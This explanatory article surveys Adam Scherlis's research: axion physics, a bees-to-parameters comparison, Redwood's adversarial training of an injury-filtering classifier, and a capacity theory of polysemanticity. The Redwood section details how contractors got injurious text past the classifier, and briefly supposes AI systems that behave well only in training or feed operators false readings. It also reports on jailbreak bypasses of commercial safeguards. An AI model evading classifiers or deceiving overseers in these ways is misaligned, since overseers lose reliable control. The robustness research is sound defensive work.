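# Adam Scherlis's research on polysemanticity, capacity and adversarial training

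## Adam Scherlis's career, public writing and the basic concepts

Adam Scherlis is a theoretical physicist who moved into AI safety research. In 2022, Scherlis worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, on training a text filter against adversaries and on a theory of how a neural network divides its limited capacity among the things it represents. In 2024 and 2025, Scherlis was at EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that builds and studies open language models, working on ways to measure how complex a trained network is. Scherlis did most of this research with others. Scherlis has also written occasionally for LessWrong, a web forum for discussing AI, reasoning and other topics.

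### From dark matter to machine learning

In 2018 Scherlis was working on dark matter at the Stanford Institute for Theoretical Physics. One candidate for dark matter is the axion, a hypothetical and extremely light particle. Physicists already knew that in the simplest axion model, axions below a certain mass would have left the universe with too much dark matter unless the axion field happened to start very close to zero. Graham and Scherlis (2018) showed in *The Stochastic Axion Scenario* that the field can get that close to zero without luck if inflation (the burst of expansion in the early universe) lasted long enough and its expansion rate was low enough.

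During inflation, the field's potential energy pulls it toward zero while quantum fluctuations give it random kicks. In the simplest case, with a field of mass m and an expansion rate H, the kicks add H³/4π² to the field's variance per unit of time, and the pull reduces the variance at a rate of 2m²/3H times its current value. The two effects cancel when the variance reaches 3H⁴/8π²m², and the variance approaches this value wherever the field started. The field ends up small but not zero, which can give the observed amount of dark matter for axion masses down to about 10⁻¹² electronvolts.

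But the field takes roughly H²/m² "e-folds" of inflation to settle, each of which stretches space by a factor of about 2.7. For an expansion rate of a million electronvolts and the lightest axions, that comes to 10³⁶ e-folds. Only the last sixty or so produce ripples on scales that astronomers can observe, so they can get little direct evidence on whether inflation lasted that long.

By January 2022 Scherlis was posting about machine learning, including a piece on a "two-head" strategy for teaching models to answer questions honestly. A year later, Scherlis published *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, which partly disagrees with the blogger Scott Alexander about language models that imitate characters. Eight days after that, Scherlis co-wrote a joke about bees that is also a decent introduction to the size of neural networks, though readers need a few terms to follow it.

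### Parameters, loss and neurons

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. For example, a simple model with two parameters, w and b, could predict a flat's rent by multiplying its floor area by w and adding b. If w is 15 and b is 100, the predicted rent for a flat of 50 square metres is 850. If the real rent is 1,000, the prediction is 150 too low.

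Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. A common choice is the squared error (22,500 for this flat), averaged over all the flats in the data. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Raising w to 18 brings this flat's loss to zero but may make the prediction for another flat worse, so training has to find values that do well across all the flats.

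Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. They train in the same way, but their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

Many of a network's parameters belong to its neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own parameter (a "weight"), adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. If such a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0 give an output of 1.5, and researchers would say that the neuron fires. Inputs of 0 and 1 give a total of −1.5, so the output is zero.

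Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the number of weights grows much faster than the number of neurons. If 1,000 neurons each take 1,000 inputs, that layer has a million weights. This is why, as Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence parameter count* (2026) explains, the total number of weights depends heavily on a model's structure and its number of layers.

Researchers generally use "model size" to mean parameter count. Size matters to them partly because of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating size to performance. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues tracked 237 milestone systems and found that size had grown ten times faster since 2018 than before, with an order-of-magnitude jump after 2020. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

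### GPT-3 in bees

Hardly anyone has a feel for 175 billion of anything. "GPT-175bee", which Scherlis and a co-author who posts as LawrenceC put on LessWrong on 8 February 2023, offers a friendlier unit. One "beepower" is a billion parameters, on the grounds that a honeybee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. (A synapse is a junction through which one nerve cell signals to another, and its strength plays roughly the part of a weight.)

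The arithmetic is short. Bees do not strictly have a forebrain, so the authors use the mushroom bodies, a region of the insect brain with a role in smell, learning and memory. These contain about 170,000 neurons, which the authors cut to roughly 140,000 because the usual counting method tends to overcount. They then assume 7,000 synapses per neuron:

140,000 × 7,000 = 980 million, or about one billion.

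GPT-3 is therefore a 175-bee model, which by the same method puts it level with a hedgehog or a quail. Ada, the smallest model OpenAI then offered to programmers, probably had 350 million parameters, or a third of a bee, which puts it level with a cricket. Google's PaLM, at 540 bees, has about as many parameters as a chinchilla has synapses, while DeepMind's Chinchilla model had only 70 bees. Nobody seems to have counted a chinchilla's synapses, so the figure of around 500 billion is borrowed from rabbits, which have a similar body weight. A later addendum puts the human neocortex at 140 trillion synapses, or 140,000 bees, which is a couple of beehives and 800 times GPT-3.

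The least certain number is the 7,000 synapses per neuron, which comes from the human brain. The authors defend it by noting that mice and humans have similar counts per neuron, but both are mammals, so the comparison doesn't cover insects. If bee neurons had only 700 synapses each, GPT-3 would be equivalent to 1,750 bees.

Asked whether a synapse and a parameter are comparable, the authors answer "kinda-ish yeah". A synapse's strength carries about five bits of recoverable information, while engineers can compress parameters to eight bits, or even four, without much loss of performance. Counted in bits, GPT-3 has the storage of somewhere between 140 and 280 bees, though storage is only one respect in which synapses and parameters might be alike.

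Readers took the comparison more seriously than its authors had. One commenter pointed out that forecasts of when AI will match people depend partly on whether artificial networks do more or less with each parameter than brains do with each synapse. The commenter thought that initial uncertainty should cover several orders of magnitude in both directions, but that the abilities of existing models had narrowed it. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, looked ten to a hundred times more efficient than the human brain on this measure, at least after very long training. Another commenter agreed that 100 trillion parameters would be far more than human-level AI needs, but thought GPT-3 was a poor basis for comparison because it already did its one task at or above human level, while brains do other things as well.

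A third commenter objected to the counting itself, arguing that total training computation, the computation per unit of time multiplied by the time, best predicts ability. On this view, a small network that trains for a very long time can match a large one that trains briefly. As evidence, the commenter said that successful networks have far more capacity than their tasks require. Engineers can prune away most of a trained network, and young children have about ten times as many synapses as adults. Someone replied that longer training can make up for small size only to a point, because the network must start out large enough to contain, by chance, a small part that training can develop into a solution. Without that part, extra training does little good, and one would need something like evolutionary search, which can be drastically less efficient.

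That last exchange seems to give the strongest reason to doubt that the bee comparison measures anything but scale. A network on a par with a hedgehog wrote passable essays, which hedgehogs cannot do, so either the exchange rate is badly off or the count does not track ability across such different systems. The LessWrong post *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning* instead compared the computation that bees and models use to learn to classify images from a few examples. It estimated, with several approximations and judgment calls, that models match bees with 1,000 times less computation. The author put that ratio into the "biological anchors" framework, which forecasts AI progress from the computing power of brains, and the framework's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2035. A fifteen-year shift from a single comparison suggests that such forecasts depend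 heavily on the exchange rate.

The claim that successful networks have spare capacity is also in tension with standard advice. Our World in Data warns that a model with too many parameters may memorize its training examples and then do badly on new ones. This does happen, yet very large networks often perform well on new data. Researchers still dispute why, and the question was part of Scherlis's later research at EleutherAI.

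### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers who want to understand what a network's parameters do usually look for features, which are properties of the input that the network may represent. Two examples are "this text is in French" and "this sentence mentions a cat".

Neural networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. A researcher could then run thousands of texts through the network, note which ones make a given neuron fire, and label it. Real neurons often can't be labeled this way because the texts that activate them have nothing in common. This is called polysemanticity. *The Story So Far*, an article on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 on its own means neither cat nor chair, so a researcher who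 studied it alone would see it respond to both and learn little.

Suppose that a neuron fires for descriptions of injuries and also for recipes. Its firing does not establish that the network has registered an injury. Switching it off, a common way to test what a neuron does, would also disturb how the network handles recipes, so any change in behaviour would be hard to interpret. Reading a list of labelled neurons also cannot rule out that the network represents a particular thing, since that thing may be spread over several neurons with other labels.

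Three neurons and three concepts are still a fairly simple case. Suppose the neurons' activities add when two concepts occur at once. Cat and chair together then make neuron 1 twice as active as the other two, whereas cat and bread do the same for neuron 2. Anyone who knew the code could tell which concepts were present. There are as many dimensions (one per neuron) as concepts, and the only difficulty is that the concepts' directions do not line up with single neurons.

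Adding a fourth neuron brings the number of pairs to six, so the same scheme has room for three more concepts: neurons 1 and 4 can mean "river", 2 and 4 "Tuesday", and 3 and 4 "violin". Six concepts now share four dimensions. This is called superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. This time some information is permanently lost. Cat with violin, chair with Tuesday, and bread with river all make the four neurons equally active, so the three cases can't be distinguished from the layer's activity. The code works perfectly as long as only one concept appears at a time, so it suits rare features.

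In exchange, the layer can represent more concepts. Ten neurons make 45 pairs, and 10,000 neurons make nearly 50 million. Real networks aren't limited to pairs, or to neurons that are simply on or off, but the count gives an idea of how tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions of concepts, as *The Story So Far* puts it. Having so many combinations also makes a network hard to interpret. Even an artificially simple network of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs to check, not counting triples. People could not map that many by hand, so researchers trained other, smaller AI systems to do it. In that 512-neuron network they found, among other things, a combination that stood for God.

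## Training a text filter against adversaries

Engineers mostly find out what a network will do by running it, because reading its neurons is a poor way to tell. Tests on typical inputs can miss failures on unusual ones. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which a model fails, developers train the model on those inputs, and the process repeats. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this at Redwood on a filter meant to keep injuries out of stories, and described the work in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Scherlis is seventh of the twelve authors, and the paper does not list their individual contributions. The authors credit the idea for the project to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was not an author.

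### Why the worst case matters

Most training aims at good average performance, which is fine for a program that recommends films but not for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 outputs. People who check 50,000 outputs will more likely than not see no failures, yet a hundred million outputs would contain about a thousand. Developers can check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards.

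A system can also fail because it meets inputs unlike any in its training data. The Redwood team therefore measured how often the filter failed on ordinary stories and how long it took someone to deliberately make it fail. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the project's leader loosely matched these measures to two strategies that a system that behaves well only in training could use. It could misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody would notice until it was in wide use, or it could wait for a clear sign that training was over.

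Injuries stood in for catastrophes because contractors could recognise them without special training. A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that a known injury was worse than the reader would expect. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries.

### The filter and its adversaries

The generator is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team had trained further on fan fiction. The team accidentally used only the alphabetical beginning of the archive, so the training data contained a lot of text about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Given three sentences of a story, the generator produces a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scores the new sentence between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards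 the sentence and the generator produces another. The system stops after 100 rejections.

The team trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. Only about 2.4% of random continuations contain an injury, so the team searched for violent passages, such as those with "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". This raised the share to 10%. When a contractor was unsure, the team counted the snippet as injurious.

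Contractors then attacked the classifier by writing their own snippets on a web page that showed its score. They could submit any snippet that they believed contained an injury but that scored below 0.05. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data. To get more examples, the team had GPT-3 paraphrase these snippets, kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier, and asked people to label them. That added another 12,514, of which only 21% were injurious. Finally, contractors reworded violent passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, starting with those that would lower it most. This produced another 4,904 snippets.

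People had to do the labelling because no program could reliably tell whether a reworded passage still contained an injury. As Ziegler told Filan, a model that could do so would have been a better classifier than the one under attack.

The team trained a new classifier after each kind of attack. For every adversarial snippet they added, they removed an ordinary one, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount. By the end, about 11% of the training snippets were adversarial.

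### What a strict threshold costs

A filter with a threshold of zero would reject every continuation, making it perfectly safe but useless. To find a workable threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, then calculated how often the filtered ones won, counting a tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

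The threshold was between 0.0017 and 0.0021, depending on the classifier, so the filter could reject any continuation that scored above about 0.2% with little noticeable loss of quality. Filtered continuations won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the comparisons.

The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, and more than half of the sentences that the generator proposed when the whole system was running. This did little harm to quality because a story can usually continue in many equally good ways. Filan pointed out that Go is different, since good moves are scarce. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a filter for that sort of task could not be so strict without a significant loss of performance.

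### Failures on ordinary stories

For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. People found injuries in 2,447 of them. The classifier trained on unaided attacks missed three of these, and the other three classifiers, including the original, missed two each.

These counts do not quite give the failure rate of the whole system, which keeps drawing sentences until one passes. Suppose that the classifier accepts only a tenth of the continuations of some bloody scene. In the test data, that scene will turn up among the accepted snippets a tenth as often as it should, because the real system would have persisted until it had an acceptable sentence. The authors corrected for this with a weight:

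weight of a snippet = 1 / (share of continuations of its prompt that the classifier accepts)

They estimated the share from 100 fresh continuations per prompt. The failure rate is the total weight of the accepted snippets that contain an injury, divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. It was 3.0 in 100,000 for the original classifier and 2.2 for the final one. The confidence intervals run from zero to 7.0 and from zero to 5.6, so the difference may well be chance. They thought even these intervals were probably too narrow.

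The original classifier had already cut injuries by a factor of about 800 without adversarial training. Nearly all the reliability on ordinary stories came from the strict threshold, and adversarial training did not measurably change that reliability.

### Failures that people look for

The training's effect was visible when contractors tried to make the filter fail. The table shows the average number of minutes they took to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

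| | Original classifier | After all adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rewriting tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The training roughly doubled contractors' search time, with or without the tool. On each day of the 14-day main experiment, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was. Other people then checked that the submitted passages contained injuries.

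The final classifier also caught most of the failures that contractors had found in earlier versions. Most of the failures they found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, which suggests that the training fixed some failures without introducing many new ones. The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled from attacks on the original classifier, a character turns out to have lost a hand. In the worst of ten from attacks on the final one, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling, which implies that he has died. But only one researcher judged the severity, and a mix-up had removed the "unsure" label from the test, so many borderline passages counted as injuries.

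Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is still much weaker evidence of safety than finding none. At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor would find about 18 in an eight-hour day, down from 37, and in a high-stakes setting even one is too many. A long search that finds no failures is at least consistent with the system being safe, though it does not prove it.

The average time also depends on who is searching. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of similar strategies. If training blocks the most popular strategy, the average time goes up even though someone with a different idea would get through as quickly as before. This is more or less what happened. A researcher using the same tool but different tactics took about an hour to get a passage past the filter in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

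### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood later added a note to its first announcement of the results, calling the tone "overly positive". Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), explained why in September 2022 in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

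The post also reported quick follow-up experiments. In one, Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. The team also found that at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier passed more than 99% of rewritten passages, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Training on the attacks had only changed scores near the bottom of the scale.

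The simplest explanation is that the model was too small to learn much from a few thousand rewritten passages. But dmz also blamed the instructions. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they tended to write passages that were barely injurious. As a result, the classifier was trained on few examples of blatant injuries in strange sentences. Rewarding contractors for severity might have produced better training data.

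The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks. If so, it had become more likely to flag text that resembled the contractors' work without getting better at detecting injuries in other text. This seems to me the most damaging criticism, because it casts doubt on the project's main positive result, the doubled search time.

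The task was also a problem because a classifier can miss an injury when it does not understand the sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that improvement would teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood worries about disasters that take skill to cause, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A system with that much skill should also be able to avoid causing such a disaster. dmz therefore proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator to avoid them. A weak model would then almost never fail, since it would rarely produce a vivid injury by accident.

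Readers disagreed about how much the exploding-eyes passage proved. Quintin Pope found that GPT-3 classified it correctly when told to reason step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising because the passage came from an attack on a different model, and that the important question is how easily someone can find failures by attacking the model being tested. Pope answered that GPT-3 also got the passage wrong when asked directly, so the step-by-step reasoning had made a difference. Neither had attacked a classifier that reasons step by step, which would have settled the question.

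Redwood did not treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because its own mistakes could explain the results. Ziegler said that fixing those mistakes would basically mean starting again, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks. The team moved to tasks in which a program can check for failures, so it no longer had to wait for contractors.

### Safety classifiers since 2022

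AI companies use trained classifiers to protect their products. Anthropic's 2025 version, trained on artificial examples based on written rules, cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also increased the compute needed by 23.7%. The next version adds only about 1%, because it runs a light check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on anything suspicious. It refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, whereas Redwood's filter rejected a quarter of harmless snippets. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no single attack had drawn answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Long searches can still miss weaknesses. Participants in a public bug bounty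 made about 100,000 attempts on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and found only two bypasses, each limited to a specific task, as SC Media reported. Another bypass was discovered after the release and prompted US export controls. A new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic has since automated much of the search. By October 2026 it had met its goal of building a system that finds weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

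## How a network divides its capacity among features

Polysemanticity is one reason that labelling a network's neurons works poorly, even when another AI system does it. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons.

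*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats polysemanticity as a result of limited capacity. A layer has a fixed number of dimensions. If there are more useful features than dimensions, training can give some features a whole dimension each, make others share, and leave the rest out. For one small model, the paper calculates exactly how much capacity each feature gets.

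### What capacity measures

A layer represents each feature with an embedding vector, which has a direction and a length. The dot product of two vectors (multiply their matching coordinates and add up the results) measures how much they overlap. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the embedding vectors of N features, the capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + … + (wᵢ · w_N)²]

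The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature's vector with itself, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with all the vectors, including itself. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning a whole dimension, and a feature the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0.

Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a dot product of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, so each has a capacity of 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. If they pointed in opposite directions, each would have a capacity of 0.5. Capacity also depends on length. Doubling the length of the first vector in the 60-degree pair raises its capacity to 0.94 and lowers the other's to 0.5.

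Capacity also has a statistical meaning. Suppose a later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of w₁ with the activity of the original 60-degree pair. The result is the value of feature 1 plus half the value of feature 2. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, 80% of the variation in that reading comes from feature 1.

Scherlis proved that the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. Shortly before, Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used the same quantity in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), calling it "dimensionality". In experiments at Anthropic, they noticed that it seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when features were packed efficiently.

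The capacities of the 60-degree pair add up to only 1.6 in a two-dimensional plane, leaving 0.4 of a dimension unused. A better method of reading the features could still separate them completely, because their vectors are not parallel. Scherlis therefore proposed an alternative definition, which first stretches the space until the vectors spread evenly in all directions. Under that definition, both features have a capacity of 1. The two definitions agree whenever a layer uses all its capacity, and the authors left open which is more useful in realistic networks.

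### The allocation rule

If giving a feature more capacity never makes the loss worse, the best network uses all its capacity, and the only question is how to divide it among features.

Consider two features, A and B, that each have part of a dimension. If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more at A than at B, then moving some from B to A improves the network. A division can be optimal only when no such move helps, so the marginal fall in loss (the fall per small addition of capacity) must be the same for every partly represented feature. The exceptions are features at the limits. A very important feature may still offer a larger marginal fall when it already has a whole dimension, and an unimportant one may offer too little to deserve any capacity at all. In symbols, with λ as the common marginal value:

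- if Cᵢ is between 0 and 1, the marginal fall equals λ;
- if Cᵢ = 1, it is at least λ;
- if Cᵢ = 0, it is at most λ.

Sharing is optimal only when the features' marginal values are equal and returns diminish. Suppose A and B have equal marginal values and a little capacity moves from A to B. If returns diminish, the next addition to B is now worth less than the next addition to A, so the original split was best. If returns increase, the next addition to B is worth more, and moving more capacity keeps helping until B has a whole dimension or A has nothing.

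The argument does not depend on the exact formula for capacity, but it requires that for any division within the limits, some set of vectors produces it. Co-author Joe Benton proved this for the formula used here.

### True and hallucinated correlations

Whether giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing returns depends on the task. Scherlis, Kshitij Sachan and Buck Shlegeris built a model simple enough to solve with algebra. Its inputs are independent features x₁, x₂, …, each with mean zero and variance one. The correct output is a weighted sum of their squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where each coefficient v is the importance of its feature. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds these squares and a constant.

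A neuron that reads two features at once makes a characteristic mistake. Squaring x₁ + x₂ gives x₁² + x₂², which is useful, plus 2x₁x₂, which is no part of the correct answer. The authors call these extra terms "hallucinated correlations". The average squared error is

(k − 1) × Σ(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 × Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the squared length of feature i's vector and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features, counting each pair in both orders. The first part is the cost of getting the true correlations wrong, and the second is the cost of the hallucinated ones.

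The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of x⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. In the paper's example, a feature is present with probability p. Its value is spread uniformly around zero when it is present and is zero otherwise. Its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so it is 3 for a feature present 60% of the time, 9 at 20% and 90 at 2%. Making features rarer while holding their variance at one increases the loss from missing true correlations but not the loss from hallucinated ones, so sharing becomes more favorable.

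The overlaps in the second part of the loss can be rewritten in terms of capacity, with no loose ends: feature i contributes 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ − 2nᵢ², whatever the other vectors are doing. Choosing the best vector length for each capacity then gives

marginal fall in loss = 2 × [(k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2)]²

Returns diminish if k is above 3, because the denominator grows with C. They increase if k is below 3, because the denominator shrinks as C grows, and they are constant if k is exactly 3.

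### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose six features have to fit into three dimensions and each is present 20% of the time, so the kurtosis is 9. If the features are equally important, each gets a capacity of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the importance of one feature changes while the other five stay at 1.

| Importance of the varied feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
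|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The allocation rule gives the exact limits. When the varied feature gets no capacity, the other five have 0.6 each, and the marginal value of capacity for each of them is 4.08. For the varied feature, the marginal value at zero capacity is 32v², which reaches 4.08 when v is about 0.36, so the feature gets no capacity below that importance. When the varied feature has a whole dimension, the other five have 0.4 each, and the marginal value for each of them is 6.61. The marginal value for the varied feature is then 2v², so it keeps the whole dimension once v passes about 1.82.

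Rarer features widen the range in which sharing is best. If each is present only 2% of the time, the limits become about 0.04 and 2.42. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing is never best. The three most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest, so the varied feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as its importance passes that of the others. When kurtosis rises above 3, this jump becomes a gradual transition. The authors compare that change to phase changes in physics, but note that the analogy is imperfect.

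They also trained small networks that used ReLU or GELU, two common nonlinear functions, instead of squaring. The general pattern was the same, with sharp transitions for common features and shared dimensions for rare ones.

### Blocks and the reading of neurons

Different arrangements of the feature vectors can give the same capacities. Scherlis worked out every arrangement that uses all of a layer's capacity and found that the features always split into blocks. Vectors in different blocks are perpendicular, so features interfere only within their own block. Inside a block, the vectors spread evenly over the block's dimensions, and a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector. The capacities in a block add up to its number of dimensions. For example, three vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to each other in a plane form a two-dimensional block, and each has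 a capacity of 2/3.

Six features with a capacity of 0.5 each could therefore form three blocks, each with two vectors pointing in opposite directions along one line, or a single block in which all six vectors overlap with one another. A researcher would much prefer the three pairs, because suitably chosen axes would each carry just two features, while any choice of axes for the single large block would mix many.

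The quadratic model puts all features in one large block, except those it ignores or gives a whole dimension. The table helps to explain why. When all six features are equally important, three pairs would give the same loss as a single block. When one feature has an importance of 1.5, the best capacities are 0.82 for that feature and 0.44 for each of the others. No two of these add up to 1, as they would have to in a pair, but a large block allows any division.

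Anthropic's toy model tends to form small blocks. Elhage and colleagues trained it to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, rather than compute something with them. The network recovers each feature by taking a dot product, adding a constant, and setting negative results to zero (the ReLU function). When the features were common, a network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

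Opposite pairs work well in this model because the ReLU removes negative interference. If only one feature of a pair is present, its partner's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected squared error for the simplest case, where each of two features is either 0 or 1. If each is present 20% of the time, keeping one and always reading the other as zero gives an error of 0.2. Storing both as a pair fails only when they occur together, which gives an error of 0.08.

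With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the capacities in Anthropic's model clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small blocks suit this model because the network can change the lengths of the vectors in one block without affecting the others. In a large block, the capacities fix all the relative lengths. This does not hurt the quadratic model, whose best lengths follow the capacities anyway. If architecture affects block size in larger networks too, developers might be able to choose designs with neurons that are easier to interpret. However, Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry they found might be partly peculiar to the toy model and called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

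### Unknown features and other causes

The quadratic model's features are independent and known to the experimenters in advance, but real features are often related. In Anthropic's experiments, features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular vectors, while features that never did tended to get opposite ones. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, point out that some sharing may be useful. A model might put the days of the week in a shared space because it needs their cyclic order, and treating all overlap as a drawback of compression would miss this.

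Readers asked the authors online how the method could work on large networks. The authors replied that it applies layer by layer if the features are known, and that finding those features is the main obstacle. Another reader asked whether a modified loss with non-diminishing returns could remove polysemanticity. The authors agreed that increasing returns would do this, but they had no general definition of capacity across architectures and loss functions, so it was not obvious what to penalise. They also thought that making a language model less polysemantic might hurt its performance.

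The reader then proposed getting around the obstacle by repeatedly finding the feature with the most troublesome returns and flattening those returns. One author encouraged people to try this but worried that the search would find a mixture of features, since a mixture can reduce the loss more at the margin than any real feature. That seems a serious problem, because the procedure could then flatten the returns on something that was never a feature of the data.

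The paper is also limited to one cause of polysemanticity, superposition. Superposition guarantees polysemanticity because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains, a network with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, rotating two perpendicular feature vectors by 45 degrees from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, although each feature still has a capacity of 1.

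Some tasks also call for mixed neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply x by y. The network approximates the squares of x + y and x − y and takes the difference, so a neuron may fire when either input is large, even though the network has more neurons than inputs. Mixed neurons can also arise by accident, when random starting values push several features toward the same neuron and nothing later separates them. The capacity account explains why sharing can be optimal, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

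### Later work on superposition

Researchers still use the capacity account. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites it as a theory of polysemanticity. Ivanov and colleagues use eigenspaces to show that features in Anthropic's toy model must form evenly spread groups when they use all the capacity, and some of their tools apply to any weight matrix. Shi and colleagues caution that, despite its name, capacity describes how vectors overlap and does not establish how accurately a network can recover a feature or whether it uses the feature.

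More recent experiments complicate the idea that rarity decides whether features share neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 rare features. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which looked like evidence that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task unintentionally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

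On a clean version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained on squared error handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, which gives large errors much more weight, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Rarity alone was therefore not enough to make the network share neurons among features. The allocation rule could still hold, since a different penalty can change how much a feature benefits from extra capacity, but the kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model.

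Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A small change to an input can activate many overlapping features at once, and their interference can push the output toward a wrong answer. In Anthropic's toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. In a synthetic test, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once there were enough dimensions to keep the classes apart. The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, and researchers disagree about how much superposition matters there.

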